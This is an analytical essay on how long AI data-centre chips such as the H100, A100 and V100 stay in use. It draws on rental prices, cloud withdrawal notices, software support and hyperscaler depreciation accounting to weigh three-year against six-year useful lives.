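*AI Chip Lifespans*, a post by Mihir Kshirsagar of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, makes the best-developed case for short economic lives. It responds to NVIDIA's claim that old chips have plenty of buyers. NVIDIA says a chip moves from training to inference (running finished models) and then to general scientific computing, and that each move extends its life. Kshirsagar accepts the logic but argues that it depends on three conditions and that none of them holds.

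First, resale requires enough buyers. NVIDIA's data centre revenue exceeds $115 billion a year, and the market for used chips is a fraction of that. Most businesses rent computing power instead of running their own machines. A buyer of used H100s also needs power, cooling and expertise, so the potential buyers are largely the same companies that want to sell.

Second, new chips must not arrive faster than the market can absorb the old ones. NVIDIA releases a new generation every 12 to 18 months. Kshirsagar compares this to Tesla's price cuts on new cars, after which used Teslas lost 25% to 30% of their value a year. Each new generation also does more work per watt, so a data centre short of power can multiply its revenue per kilowatt by replacing old chips. This is the second test above.

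Third, rents should show strong demand for older chips. Kshirsagar cites December 2025 rents from the data company Silicon Data of $2.10 an hour for an H100 and $1.35 for an A100, and concludes that prices had collapsed to operating cost plus a small margin. On the same company's index, Blackwell chips were roughly 25 times more efficient. He argued that once Blackwell chips were available in large numbers, running H100s in power-constrained data centres would become "untenable at any rental price".

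The claim about margins is wrong. At those prices, both chips earned more than three times the deliberately high cash costs assumed above, and more than 20 times their electricity costs. The rents may have been too low to justify buying a new H100, but they were high enough to justify running one already installed.

The 25-fold gap is also a poor guide to what customers will pay. By NVIDIA's ratings for 16-bit arithmetic, a GB300 does only about 1.3 times as much work per watt as an H100, which does about 1.8 times as much as an A100. Much larger gains come from shorter number formats and from models that make full use of a 72-GPU rack. SemiAnalysis gives an even higher figure, 30 times as many tokens (pieces of text) per second on advanced models, but that figure compares Blackwell chips today with H100-generation chips a year earlier, so it includes the effect of a year of software improvements.

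The gap is much smaller on more ordinary work. Ornn calculated the rental cost of producing a million tokens on fully used chips. With Llama 2 70B, an older model that uses all its parameters for every token, the cost was $0.26 on an H100 and $0.16 on a Blackwell B200. If the B200 produced 25 times as much as the H100 at those costs, its rent would be about 15 times as high. In SemiAnalysis' index, its rent is only 1.3 times as high, at $3.68 against $2.82. A B200 server draws about 1.4 times as much power as an H100 server, so at index prices the B200 earns slightly less rent per kilowatt.

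The A100 did best on gpt-oss-120b, a model that uses only a small share of its parameters for each token. It cost $0.12 per million tokens, compared with $0.15 on a B200 and $0.27 on an H100. The measurements for the two older chips came from different setups, so the exact ranking is uncertain. The A100's advantage also comes from its low rent, so it helps explain why customers still want the chip at that price but is little evidence of how efficiently the chip uses electricity.

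Events in 2026 also went against the prediction. H100 rents rose even as Blackwell chips arrived in large numbers. Between March and September, A100 spot rents rose 20%, even though providers offered 13% more A100s. Occupancy rose from 74% to 90% over the same period, so the number of A100s rented out must have grown by about 37%. CoreWeave also renewed some A100 contracts for three years at typical one-year prices.

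One reason is that power stopped being the main bottleneck. SemiAnalysis (2026) reports that a lack of data centre capacity held back growth in 2025, but by early 2026 the limit was chip production. Operators can't replace old chips if they can't get new ones. Kshirsagar's comparison with Tesla also depends on new products getting cheaper, but server prices rose.

Ma (2025), in *What happens to old AI chips?*, reports that the research firm Alpine Macro also objects that better software has made the A100 two to three times faster than at its launch, and that for inference, more old chips can often replace fewer new ones. Software improves new chips too, which weakens the first objection. It lets an A100 run today's models but doesn't necessarily narrow the gap with newer chips.

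Kshirsagar's argument about the resale market is stronger. According to Philpot, used H100s sold for as much as $50,000 at the height of the 2024 shortage, more than the retail price of a new one, and their prices fell sharply once supply recovered. Prices that volatile are a weak basis for a company's forecasts. But a low resale price usually leads the first owner to keep a chip longer, because selling it would bring in little money towards a replacement.

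The argument about revenue per kilowatt is also sound in itself. At CoreWeave's short-term prices, a company that had run out of power and could get new GPUs would have good reason to remove its A100s today. But Kshirsagar didn't foresee how hard it would be to get new GPUs.

### Why scarcity keeps old chips in service

A shortage of new chips affects the first test by raising rents. Customers who can't get a GB300 rent an H100 instead, which pushes the H100's rental price further above its cash cost. SemiAnalysis also concludes from the 2026 price rise that higher rents extend the economic life of GPUs already in use.

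In the second test, scarcity raises the price of the replacement. If new GPUs cost twice as much, $58 million per megawatt, they would have to earn about $29.8 million per megawatt-year to justify replacing an A100, up from $22.4 million. Scarcity can also raise what new chips earn, which favors replacement. But an owner can collect those higher rents only after obtaining the chips, which may take many months during a shortage.

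A glut would reverse this. If new GPU prices fell by about a third, a three-year contract at $20 million per megawatt-year would be enough to justify replacing A100s, even at current A100 rents, and a glut would lower those rents too. Owners with spare power could still run A100s at a profit for years, but owners without it would soon start removing them. If the overhang of late 2026 lasts, the owners most likely to retire A100s early are therefore those with full data centres, ready access to new chips and customers who will sign contracts for them.

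At the other extreme, if nobody could buy new accelerators, the second test would no longer apply. Owners would compare only rent with cash cost, and rents would probably rise as the remaining chips became scarcer. Nearly every accelerator would then stay in service until it broke beyond repair.

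## When have operators actually retired old accelerators?

Cloud companies warn customers before they withdraw a type of machine, so their notices show when old chips stopped being worth offering. The best-documented cases are NVIDIA's K80, P100 and V100, its leading data centre GPUs before the A100. Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure have announced withdrawal dates for most of them.

### Withdrawal dates

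The table gives the latest date each company announced. Google Cloud keeps a single schedule of discontinued features, while Microsoft publishes separate notices, such as *Migrate your NC and NC_Promo series virtual machines by September 6, 2023* for the K80. The last column measures time from when NVIDIA announced each chip, in November 2014, April 2016 and May 2017.

| Chip and cloud | First offered | Withdrawn | Years on offer | Years since NVIDIA announced the chip |
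|---|---|---|---|---|
| K80, Google | February 2017 | May 2024 | 7.2 | 9.5 |
| K80, Azure | late 2016 | September 2023 | about 6.8 | 8.8 |
| P100, Google | September 2017 | September 2026 | 9.0 | 10.4 |
| P100, Azure | – | September 2023 | – | 7.4 |
| V100, Google | May 2018 | no date listed by September 2026 | 8.3 so far | 9.3 so far |
| V100, Azure (NCv3 machines) | – | September 2025 to June 2026 | – | 8.4 to 9.1 |

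Google's start dates are when it launched public test versions, as AIwire reported in *Google Joins Rush to Nvidia Cloud GPUs* (2017) and *Google Is Latest ‘Big Three’ Cloud Provider to Offer V100 GPUs* (2018). The K80 and P100 each reached general release about seven months later.

The length of time that clouds offered each GPU model fits the common claim that they retire GPUs after seven to nine years. Many individual chips were probably younger when they were retired, because a cloud can keep adding machines after it first offers a model. For example, a K80 that Microsoft installed in 2018 would have been only five years old when Microsoft retired the model. Counting from NVIDIA's announcement exaggerates the age even more, since the first K80s reached Google's customers more than two years after the announcement.

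Wear doesn't seem to have determined these retirement dates. Microsoft withdrew the P100 on the same day as the older K80, according to Microsoft's *Migrate your NCv2 series virtual machines by September 6, 2023*. Google kept offering its P100s for three more years, until they were ten years old, which would have been difficult if the chips had been wearing out at seven.

Customers also had some influence on retirement dates. In August 2021 Microsoft announced that it would retire the K80 a year later, then added another year in response to feedback (*NC-series Azure Virtual Machines retirement extended to 31 August 2023*, 2022). According to Google Cloud, NVIDIA didn't announce the end of its K80 support until June 2022, so that announcement can't have prompted Microsoft's decision to retire the chip. Microsoft later gave V100 customers in eight regions five to nine extra months. Its migration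 guide still recommends a different V100 machine, the NDv2, to some customers, so Azure may still offer the chip.

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, began offering the K80 in autumn 2016 (AIwire, *AWS Beats Azure to K80 General Availability*, 2016) and the V100 in October 2017 (AWSInsider, *With P3 Instances, AWS Pushes Bounds of GPU Computing*, 2017). It doesn't appear to have published a withdrawal date for either, but it may have told customers directly. AWS has withdrawn at least one old machine type, the G3, which uses NVIDIA's M60, a graphics GPU from 2015. Customers have been unable to start G3 machines since January 2025.

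Google's second-generation TPU dates from 2017, but as of August 2026 Google had not yet set an end-of-support date for any size, according to Google Cloud's *TPU v2*. Google plans to withdraw two smaller NVIDIA chips, the P4 and the T4, in August 2027, when the P4 design will be almost eleven years old and the T4 almost nine.

TWSC, a smaller cloud company in Taiwan, announced in *202608 Service Upgrade and Retirement of Selected Old Generation GPU Resource Models* that it would retire its V100s and T4s at the end of August 2026. It planned to close its supercomputing service and a shared file system on the same day, which suggests that it was clearing out a whole cluster. Oak Ridge retired all of its Summit supercomputer, including the V100s, in 2024 after six years.

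None of these notices covers what happened to the chips afterwards. Their owners may have scrapped them, sold them or moved them to internal work. Ma reports that Alpine Macro sees strong demand for AI chips in China, including on the black market for American chips that Beijing has banned, so owners may be able to sell retired chips there.

### When the software moves on

A GPU needs software that still supports it. In August 2025, NVIDIA released CUDA 13, which dropped support for Volta, the V100's generation, according to NVIDIA's *CUDA Toolkit Release Notes* (2025). It also dropped Pascal, the P100's generation, and Maxwell, the one before it.

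CUDA 13 can't compile programs for the V100, but the chips still work. NVIDIA's *Navigating GPU Architecture Support* explains that CUDA's toolkit builds programs and a separate driver runs them, so existing programs keep running. Developers can still build new ones with version 12.9. The last driver branch that works with the V100 is 580, which NVIDIA will support until mid-2028, when the V100 design will be eleven years old.

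An operator can therefore carry on as before with CUDA 12.9 and driver 580. After mid-2028 the driver should still work, but NVIDIA will no longer fix security holes in it. That is a serious problem for a cloud that rents machines to strangers, but less so for a university with a closed cluster.

In practice, support problems start earlier, because AI programs depend on many layers of software and each layer drops old chips on its own schedule. NVIDIA had already ended Volta support in its ready-made packages for AI frameworks with the 25.01 release. Newer versions of cuDNN, NVIDIA's library of neural network routines, also stopped working on Volta. PyTorch, a widely used framework for building AI models, later removed the V100 from one set of downloads so that it could use the newer libraries, but kept it in an older set (*Dropping Volta support from CUDA-12.8 binaries for release 2.11*).

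According to PyTorch's *Notice* (2026), version 2.14 is the last with ready-made downloads for Volta GPUs such as the V100. From version 2.15, their owners have to compile PyTorch themselves. The project will keep one automated build with the old CUDA version to check that compiling still works.

NVIDIA released version 8.0 of AI Enterprise, its paid software suite for businesses, in November 2025 with support for the V100. In May 2026 it removed that support from version 8.1 and, retroactively, from 8.0, according to its *End of Life Notices*. Customers with V100s can stay on the 7.x branch, which still has long-term support.

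How the end of software support affects an owner depends on the workload. A V100 that has run the same image classifier since 2022 can keep doing so with its software frozen. Running a 2027 model that needs new library features may require someone to adapt the code, and that labour adds to the chip's running cost. Losing support therefore shortens a chip's economic life gradually but doesn't affect its physical life. Thirteen months after CUDA dropped the V100, Google had still not set a date for withdrawing it.

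### How long a chip trains frontier models

Developers stop using a chip for the most demanding work long before cloud providers withdraw it. Epoch AI measured the "frontier lifespan" of chip designs, the time from a chip's public release to the publication of the last known frontier model trained on it. A model counts as frontier if it was among the ten largest by training compute when it came out.

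Some chip designs may still train another frontier model, so Epoch AI excluded any that had trained one in the previous seven months. For designs from the V100 onwards, 95% of the gaps between successive frontier models trained on the same design were seven months or less.

| Chip designs | Number | Median lifespan | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier models, V100 and newer | 5 | 3.9 years | 2.3–4.5 years |
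| Frontier models, older than V100 | 7 | 2.6 years | 0.6–3.7 years |
| Notable models of any size, V100 and newer | 9 | 2.1 years | 0.3–6.5 years |

The newer designs better reflect current practice. Developers trained an average of 9.3 frontier models on each, compared with 2.1 on each older design, because they had moved to large industrial clusters. The median in the last row is lower only because that row includes several unpopular chips that developers soon stopped using.

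With only five designs, the median is the lifespan of the third-longest-lived design, so a single design could change it by months. Epoch AI also has no data on the training hardware for some models. It gives the number of frontier models as 149 in one place and 88 in another. The averages per chip imply about 80 at most, which fits the lower number better. Publication also comes weeks or months after training ends, which makes the lifespans slightly too long.

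Most chips spend less time on frontier training than their design does. If a design typically stays in use for frontier training for 3.9 years, a chip bought a year and a half after release has at most 2.4 years at the frontier. That is within the one to three years that the unnamed Alphabet architect gave for a GPU's life. Azure retired its V100-based NCv3 machines more than eight years after the V100 was announced, so much of the chip's service came after the period that Epoch AI measures.

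### From training to inference

A chip that is too slow for the largest training runs can still train smaller models. The 6.5-year maximum for notable models shows that researchers at least occasionally do this. A small job needs fewer chips, so an owner can run it on part of an old cluster without making newer chips wait for older ones.

Inference is even less demanding. According to Microsoft, the K80 was once a flagship on Azure for demanding AI work, but late in its life customers used it for small services that had to be always available, and students used it to learn GPU programming. These customers wanted the lowest price per hour, even though newer GPUs did more work per dollar. If a service receives only a few requests a minute, a GPU that is ten times as fast is idle most of the time.

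Large language models are harder to move to old chips because they need so much memory. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. It fits on two 80-gigabyte A100s but would need at least nine 16-gigabyte P100s, which would have to exchange data constantly. The P100 and K80 also lack tensor cores, the circuits for matrix arithmetic that NVIDIA introduced with the V100. Microsoft says tensor cores can make a program about ten times faster.

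The A100 and H100 have tensor cores and far more memory, so they are better suited to inference as old chips than the K80 and P100 were. Microsoft still recommends that former P100 customers move to the A100, and TWSC recommends the same to V100 customers.

Not every chip follows this path. Some owners buy new accelerators for inference from the start, and the T4 was mainly an inference chip when new. An owner short of power may also skip the later stages and replace a training cluster outright.

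### Old chips in full use

People often cite three industry statements as evidence that accelerators last much longer than three years. Google's infrastructure chief has said that the company's seven- and eight-year-old TPUs run at full utilization, and Ma reports that Alpine Macro makes the same claim. In November 2025, NVIDIA's finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors that six-year-old A100s were still fully utilized. CoreWeave reportedly has a contract for A100s that runs until 2029.

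Google's statement is good evidence that some accelerators survive for eight years and that Google still finds work for them, but it doesn't show how many have survived. Suppose a company installed 10,000 TPUs in 2018. If all the remaining chips are busy, utilization is 100% whether 9,500 still work or the company has scrapped all but 1,000.

"Full utilization" is also vague. It may mean only that every chip has a job assigned, even if the chip spends much of its time waiting for data. It also does not show that the work would pay for itself at market prices, since Google can charge its own teams whatever internal price keeps the old TPUs busy.

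Kress's statement has the same gap, and it overstates the chips' age. NVIDIA launched the A100 in May 2020, so the oldest ones were about five and a half years old at the time. NVIDIA also sells most of its GPUs to companies that keep their own records, and Kress didn't say how many A100s had shipped or were still running. Her claim fits the 90% occupancy that Ornn found for A100s in 2026, but that figure also covers only the A100s that providers still offer. NVIDIA has an interest in persuading customers that its chips hold their value.

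The CoreWeave contract is the strongest of the three as evidence of economic life, because a customer has agreed to pay for years ahead. By 2029 the oldest A100s will be nine years old and the newest about five. By contrast, Google Cloud has stopped selling three-year commitments for the T4 ahead of the chip's withdrawal in 2027. CoreWeave's three-year renewals for other A100s suggest its confidence in the chip isn't limited to one customer.

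But the contract is for a service, so CoreWeave can replace failed A100s with spares, and the customer might never notice if a tenth of the GPUs broke before 2029. The contract also covers only the A100s that someone wanted to keep renting, so we can't infer from it how many A100s other owners have already scrapped.

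## What useful lives do companies put in their accounts?

Large cloud companies now assume a useful life of five or six years for most of their servers, although they have kept some old GPU models on offer for seven to nine years. A useful life is an estimate for a whole class of assets, and individual chips can stay in use after it ends. Alphabet assumes six years, for example, but Google still runs eight-year-old TPUs. Alphabet has probably already charged their full cost as an expense, so they no longer add to its depreciation.

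The estimate of useful life changes reported profit. Suppose a company buys $100 billion of servers and expects no resale value. Straight-line depreciation is $33.3 billion a year over three years, or $16.7 billion a year over six. Using six years instead of three raises the company's profit before tax by $16.7 billion a year for the first three years and lowers it by the same amount in each of the next three.

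A company that spends the same amount on servers every year would eventually report the same annual depreciation with a three-year life as with a six-year life. If it bought $100 billion of servers a year, it would be depreciating three years' purchases at $33.3 billion each or six years' purchases at $16.7 billion each, which is $100 billion either way. The choice matters much more while spending is growing. If spending has doubled every year and reaches $100 billion this year, this year's depreciation is $58.3 billion with a three-year life and $32.8 billion with a six-year life.

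### From three or four years to six

The big internet companies have been lengthening their assumed lives since 2020, according to Elder, in *Big tech’s $680bn buy-now-book-later problem*, an article for the Financial Times. As Cooper (2026), in *Hyperscaler depreciation*, explains, server lives were commonly three or four years before these changes and are five or six now. ("Hyperscaler" is the industry's name for the largest cloud companies.)

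The table lists the main changes from 2022 to 2025. The Amazon rows come from Hudson Labs' *Amazon Server and Networking Equipment Useful Life Changes*, which compiles Amazon's filings. Hudson Labs also compiled Meta's figures, and Alphabet's come from Elder. Microsoft and Oracle disclosed their changes in their annual reports.

| Company | Equipment | Change in useful life | In effect from | Stated effect |
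|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Servers | 4 to 5 years | January 2022 | $3.6 billion less depreciation in 2022, including networking |
| Amazon | Networking equipment | 5 to 6 years | January 2022 | Included above |
| Microsoft | Servers and networking equipment | 4 to 6 years | July 2022 | $3.7 billion more operating income in fiscal 2023 |
| Alphabet | Data centre equipment | Up by one or two years, to 6 | 2023 | $3 billion added to its 2023 earnings forecast |
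| Amazon | Servers | 5 to 6 years | January 2024 | $3.2 billion less depreciation in 2024 |
| Oracle | Servers | 5 to 6 years | June 2024 | – |
| Amazon | Some servers and networking equipment | 6 to 5 years | January 2025 | $1.4 billion more depreciation in 2025 |
| Meta | Most servers and network assets | 4–5 to 5.5 years | January 2025 | $2.92 billion less depreciation in 2025 |

The figures in the last column aren't fully comparable. Amazon's include equipment it bought during the year. Meta's figure covers only equipment already in service at the end of 2024, so its full saving was larger.

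These amounts are large but don't account for most of the companies' profits. Amazon's 2024 change added $2.5 billion to its net income, about 4% of the $59.2 billion it earned that year.

Companies that specialize in renting out GPUs have used a wider range of useful lives. In 2025 CoreWeave assumed six years, Lambda reportedly five and Nebius four, although all three rent out similar NVIDIA hardware. Assuming no resale value, Nebius would report 50% more depreciation than CoreWeave on the same chip in each of the first four years.

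### Why a change applies only to future years

Accounting rules treat a new estimate differently from a mistake. A company that overlooked or misused facts it already had must correct the accounts it has published. But if it learns something new, such as that customers are abandoning old chips faster than it expected, its earlier estimate may have been reasonable when it made it. Restating the old accounts would mean judging them with hindsight. The company therefore leaves past years alone and spreads whatever cost remains over the years that remain:

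new yearly charge = (book value − expected resale value) ÷ remaining years.

Book value is the part of the cost that the company has not yet charged as an expense. In the $100 billion example with a six-year life, the company has charged $33.3 billion after two years and has $66.7 billion left. If it then cuts the total life to four years, it must charge the rest over the next two years, so its yearly depreciation doubles from $16.7 billion to $33.3 billion.

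| Year | Six years throughout | Cut from six to four after year two | Four years throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $16.7bn | $16.7bn | $25bn |
| 2 | $16.7bn | $16.7bn | $25bn |
| 3 | $16.7bn | $33.3bn | $25bn |
| 4 | $16.7bn | $33.3bn | $25bn |
| 5 | $16.7bn | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | $16.7bn | 0 | 0 |
| Total | $100bn | $100bn | $100bn |

If the company had assumed a four-year life from the start, it would have charged $8.3 billion more in each of the first two years. It now has to charge that difference in years three and four instead. The expense therefore doubles from year two to year three, although the same servers are doing the same work.

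Lengthening a life has the opposite effect. If the same servers start with a four-year life, $50 billion of their cost is still on the books after two years. Extending the life to six years at that point spreads the $50 billion over the remaining four years, at $12.5 billion a year. That is half the old charge, and less than the $16.7 billion a year the company would have reported if it had assumed six years from the start. So for a while after an extension, reported profits are higher than they would have been if the company had used either life throughout.

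This extra benefit fades as the older equipment reaches the end of its accounting life. Amazon's saving from its 2024 extension fell from $897 million in the first quarter to $760 million in the third, even though the company kept buying servers. This is probably because some machines would have been fully depreciated during 2024 under a five-year life but were still adding to the expense under a six-year life.

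### The split of 2025

On 1 January 2025 Amazon and Meta changed their estimates of useful life in opposite directions. After a study of its servers and networking equipment, Amazon cut the life of a "subset" from six years to five, a year after raising the life of all its servers to six. Amazon's *Description of Business, Accounting Policies, and Supplemental Disclosures*, a note to its 2024 accounts, attributes the cut to a faster pace of technology development, particularly in AI. The reason was therefore obsolescence, and the note doesn't mention any rise in failures.

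Amazon expected the shorter life to lower its operating income by $0.7 billion in 2025, counting only equipment it already owned. Amazon (2026) puts the increase in depreciation at $1.4 billion for the year, because it also counts equipment bought during 2025. The quarterly effect grew from $217 million to $280 million, then to $392 million and roughly $500 million, so Amazon was evidently adding a lot of equipment with the shorter life. It hasn't specified what the subset contains. Given the reason for the cut, it probably includes AI servers, but it may include other machines too.

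Amazon also decided, mostly in late 2024, to retire some servers and networking equipment early. It recorded about $920 million of accelerated depreciation and related charges for the fourth quarter and expected another $600 million in 2025. If a company depreciates a $60,000 server evenly over six years, it charges $2,500 a quarter. If it decides after three years to remove the server within a quarter, it has to charge the remaining $30,000 in that quarter. Some of Amazon's cost carried over into 2025, presumably because part of the equipment was still running at the end of 2024.

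The early retirements are better evidence of economic life than the new five-year estimate, because Amazon was deciding what to do with machines it already had. They show that some equipment stopped being worth keeping before its accounting life ended. But Amazon hasn't published how many machines it removed, how old they were or whether any held accelerators. The $920 million is also only 0.4% of the $252.7 billion of property and equipment on its books at the end of 2024, which includes warehouses and other buildings.

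On the same day that Amazon shortened its estimate of server lives, it raised its estimate for heavy equipment from ten years to thirteen. Amazon expected the equipment change to add about $0.9 billion to operating income in 2025, more than the $0.7 billion it expected to lose from the server change. The heavy equipment belongs mainly to its retail business, however, so the higher server expense still showed up in the results of AWS.

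Meta (2025) made the opposite decision in the same month, announcing that it had raised the useful life of certain servers and network assets to 5.5 years after an assessment. It forecast a saving of about $2.9 billion for the year. The actual saving was $2.92 billion, which added $2.59 billion to net income, or $1.00 per share.

The two decisions brought the companies' estimates closer together, though people often cite them as proof that the estimates are arbitrary. Amazon had assumed six years and Meta four to five. Afterwards, Amazon assumed five years for the affected equipment and Meta 5.5 for most of its own. On $100 billion of servers, annual depreciation would be $20 billion over five years and $18.2 billion over 5.5. The businesses also differ, since Amazon has to offer hardware that outside customers want to rent, while Meta mostly runs its own services and can choose which of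 them to put on older machines.

Amazon's filings up to the first quarter of 2026, compiled by Hudson Labs, show no further change to useful lives. Depreciation at AWS rose from $2.8 billion in the first quarter of 2024 to $7.3 billion in the first quarter of 2026, or from 11% of its sales to 19%. Most of that rise came from equipment purchases, since the shorter life added only $1.4 billion in all of 2025. In September 2026, Cooper still gave five or six years as the usual life for servers.

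The biggest later change came in July 2026, when Microsoft extended the assumed life of its data centres and offices from 15 years to 25, starting with its 2027 fiscal year. Its finance chief, Amy Hood, said the change reflected the company's operating history and how it expected to use the buildings, CFO Dive reported. Nothing in the announcement suggests that Microsoft also changed the assumed life of its servers.

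The new building life also reduced Microsoft's forecast of capital spending for 2026 from about $190 billion to about $175 billion, according to Quartz (2026). PYMNTS's *Microsoft Extends Data Center Lifespans to Soften AI Buildout Costs* links the forecast to how the company will classify future leases. US rules generally treat a lease as a purchase if it runs for most of the asset's life, which companies commonly take to mean at least 75%. A 15-year lease on a new building covers all of a 15-year life but only 60% of a 25-year life, so it no longer counts towards capital spending unless it meets another test for a purchase. The forecast can therefore fall by billions of dollars even if Microsoft plans to use the same number of buildings.

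### Choosing a life and checking it

A company normally estimates the useful life of its servers from the ages at which it removed earlier ones, its plans to replace the current ones and what it expects from new hardware. Amazon continually reviews the useful lives of its equipment and studies each type separately. Removal records for H100s and newer accelerators don't yet reach year six, so companies have to rely on records for older chips, which were cheaper and used less power, or on their own forecasts of demand.

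The US auditing standard on accounting estimates, AS 2501, gives auditors three approaches, which they can combine. They can test the company's method and data, compare the company's estimate with their own, or look at what happened after the date of the accounts. If a company says its servers last six years, an auditor might check whether it really keeps them that long and whether its budget assumes it will replace them sooner, which would contradict the estimate. If the records and plans fit both five years and six, the auditor can accept either. An audit opinion therefore shows that the auditor judged the estimate reasonable, but it doesn't measure how long the chips will last.

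Cooper thinks companies can assign different useful lives to similar equipment without either being wrong. Each company estimates how long it, rather than any later owner, will use the equipment, so different plans justify different lives. Resale value can also make the annual depreciation the same. A company that plans to sell its $100 billion of servers after three years for $50 billion depreciates the other $50 billion, or about $16.7 billion a year. A company that keeps the same servers for six years and expects no resale value depreciates the same amount each year.

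That argument works only if the expected resale value is realistic. Prices for used H100s have swung too widely for anyone to be confident of recovering half the purchase price after three years, especially a company that would have to sell hundreds of thousands of chips at once. Without that resale value, the three-year owner's depreciation charge would be twice as high.

Cooper also argues that managers have a reason to choose realistic lives, because a life that is too long leads later to higher depreciation or a loss on retired equipment, which they must explain to investors. This constraint is weak, partly because companies may, as Cooper acknowledges, exclude disposal losses from the adjusted profit figures they present alongside the official ones. A long life also raises reported profit first, and while spending is growing quickly, the reduction in depreciation on new equipment can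 exceed the late charges on old equipment for years.

Outsiders can't easily check these estimates. Elder complains that Alphabet, like its peers, publishes so little about its depreciation that it is impossible to know why it chose a six-year useful life. This lack of detail is one reason the investor Michael Burry could accuse the industry of understating its expenses, and one reason the companies' defenders can't settle the matter with public data.

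### When chips share a life with other equipment

None of the useful lives in the table applies to accelerators alone. Amazon's covers "servers and networking equipment", a class that can include an eight-GPU machine, an ordinary web server and a network switch. A company that assumes six years for such a class may expect its GPUs to last four years and its switches eight.

International rules limit this kind of averaging. Cooper explains that they require a company to depreciate separately each part that makes up a significant share of an asset's cost. An airline, for example, may have to use one life for an aircraft's frame and another for other parts. Under US rules, companies may do this but don't have to. They must spread an asset's cost over its life in a systematic and rational way, but they have considerable freedom to decide what counts as one asset. Cooper considers this a more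 serious problem than whether the companies are honest, because it can make the expense too low in the early years.

Suppose a company spends $60 million on accelerators that will last four years and $40 million on racks, cabling and power equipment that will last twelve. If it depreciates them separately, it charges $15 million a year for the accelerators and $3.3 million for the rest, a total of $18.3 million. If it instead depreciates the whole purchase over the cost-weighted average life of 7.2 years, it charges $13.9 million a year, or 24% less. When the accelerators reach the end of their four years, $26.7 million of their cost is still on the books.

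Grouping doesn't have to reduce the expense. If the company chose a single life of about 5.5 years, it would charge $18.3 million a year at first, the same as with separate lives. Problems arise when long-lived equipment raises the average and the company applies that average to chips it will replace much sooner. Companies can also divide their equipment more finely than US rules require, as Amazon did when it gave one subset of its servers a shorter life. Because the published classes are broad, investors usually can't tell whether a company has done this for its accelerators.

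US rules also allow a company to group assets when it checks whether its equipment has lost value. If the resale price of its GPUs collapses, the company doesn't have to write them down straight away. It first estimates the cash it will get from the smallest group of assets with its own identifiable income, which may be an entire data centre with its chips, buildings and power supply. It records a loss, called an impairment, only if the expected cash is less than the group's book value.

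Amazon recorded about $1.3 billion of impairments in 2025, but it says they relate mainly to physical stores. A rented-out GPU can lose most of its resale value and still bring in enough cash to avoid an impairment. The loss then reduces profit gradually through annual depreciation, unless the owner shortens the chip's estimated useful life or retires it.

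## Is three years or six closer to the truth?

Owners keep data centre accelerators in use for closer to six years than three, at least for the models old enough to judge, though a chip's time in frontier training is closer to three. The oldest H100s are about four years old, so nobody can yet confirm a six-year life for them or for anything newer.

### Burry's $176 billion

In November 2025 Michael Burry, the investor known for betting against the US housing market before the 2008 crash, accused Microsoft, Meta, Alphabet, Amazon and Oracle of overstating their profits. He argued that they were buying chips and servers with a product cycle of two to three years while assuming ever longer lives for them. He estimated that they would understate depreciation by about $176 billion from 2026 to 2028. Fortune (2025) reported that this would inflate profits by 26.9% at Oracle and 20.8% at Meta.

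Parker, who runs the investment firm Buxton Helmsley, explains in *The Useful Life Question* that these percentages are for 2028. Parker won't endorse Burry's dollar figures without a model linking each company's purchases to its depreciation schedule. Burry doesn't appear to have published one. IBTimes UK's *Michael Burry Reveals 'Sinister' Accounting Tricks of Mag 7 Firms* gives a much higher figure for Oracle, as much as 62% through 2028, and without the model we can't tell why the two figures differ.

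The total itself is easy to reproduce in outline. Suppose the five companies together buy equipment worth S in each of the three years, and that it really lasts three years while they depreciate it over six. Each year's purchases are then under-depreciated by S/3 − S/6, or S/6 a year. One year's purchases count in 2026, two years' in 2027 and three years' in 2028:

(1 + 2 + 3) × S/6 = S.

An understatement of $176 billion therefore requires purchases of $176 billion a year.

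| Year | Depreciation over three years | Depreciation over six years | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $58.7bn | $29.3bn | $29.3bn |
| 2027 | $117.3bn | $58.7bn | $58.7bn |
| 2028 | $176.0bn | $88.0bn | $88.0bn |
| Total | $352.0bn | $176.0bn | $176.0bn |

S depends on the lives assumed. If the equipment lasts only two years, purchases of $117 billion a year are enough. If it lasts three years and the companies assume five, they would need to buy $220 billion a year. *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026) reports that the four largest buyers planned to invest about $670 billion in 2026. Even $220 billion is only about a third of that. Equipment bought before 2024 lowers the total, because with a three-year life the companies would have finished depreciating it by 2026. Still, if Burry is right about the lives, $176 billion may well be too low given what the companies now spend.

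His window also ends in the year with the widest gap. If purchases stay level, the gap shrinks to $58.7 billion in 2029 and disappears by 2031. It would last longer only if spending kept growing.

The estimate that chips have a useful life of two to three years is the weak part of the case. Old chips don't stop working when NVIDIA releases new ones, and the V100 was still for rent in 2026, two generations after its successor, the A100, came out. Burry answers that a chip can be in use without being profitable. In a passage that *Mind The GAAP Again* (2026) quotes, he compares old chips to the planes that airlines keep for the Thanksgiving rush, which barely make money. The post adds that old chips earn well only because customers can't get enough new ones, and that the old chips' value will vanish when the shortage ends.

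In AFP's *AI's $400 bn problem* (2025), two other critics argue that chips have short lives. Mihir Kshirsagar of Princeton also puts the realistic life at two to three years. Gil Luria of the financial firm D.A. Davidson expects chips to lose 85% to 90% of their market value within three to four years, and says they sometimes burn out because they run so hot. AFP supports the point about burnout with the 9% failure rate from Meta's Llama 3 run, but that rate counts stopped jobs rather than dead chips.

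### Brightman's three years

Brightman (2026), a partner at the investment firm Research Affiliates, also reaches three years in *When Will AI Be Both Powerful and Profitable?*, but with a different argument. He accepts that old chips rarely fail but argues that falling rental prices end their economic life early. He tests whether a chip's revenue covers its operating costs, a year's depreciation and an 8% return on its remaining book value. He assumes that customers rent the chip for 60% of the hours in a year and that its owner depreciates it over five years.

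An H100 passes this test easily at first. Tully (2026), in *The hidden menace behind Big Tech's AI arms race*, reports that it makes $36,000 in its second year, a 137% return on book value. In the fourth year it loses about $4,400, or 34%. Both pairs of numbers imply a purchase price of about $32,500, which makes depreciation $6,500 a year and the required return in year four about $1,000. The model's operating surplus for that year follows from these:

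−$4,400 + $6,500 + $1,000 ≈ $3,100.

The chip still brings in $3,100 more than it costs to run, which Brightman acknowledges is why the owner keeps running it. The loss appears only because the model assumes a five-year life. If the owner had depreciated the chip over three years, the life Brightman considers realistic, there would be no depreciation left to charge in year four and the chip would show a profit of $3,100. By the definition of economic life used here, the chip's life hasn't ended, although nobody would buy a new one to earn that little.

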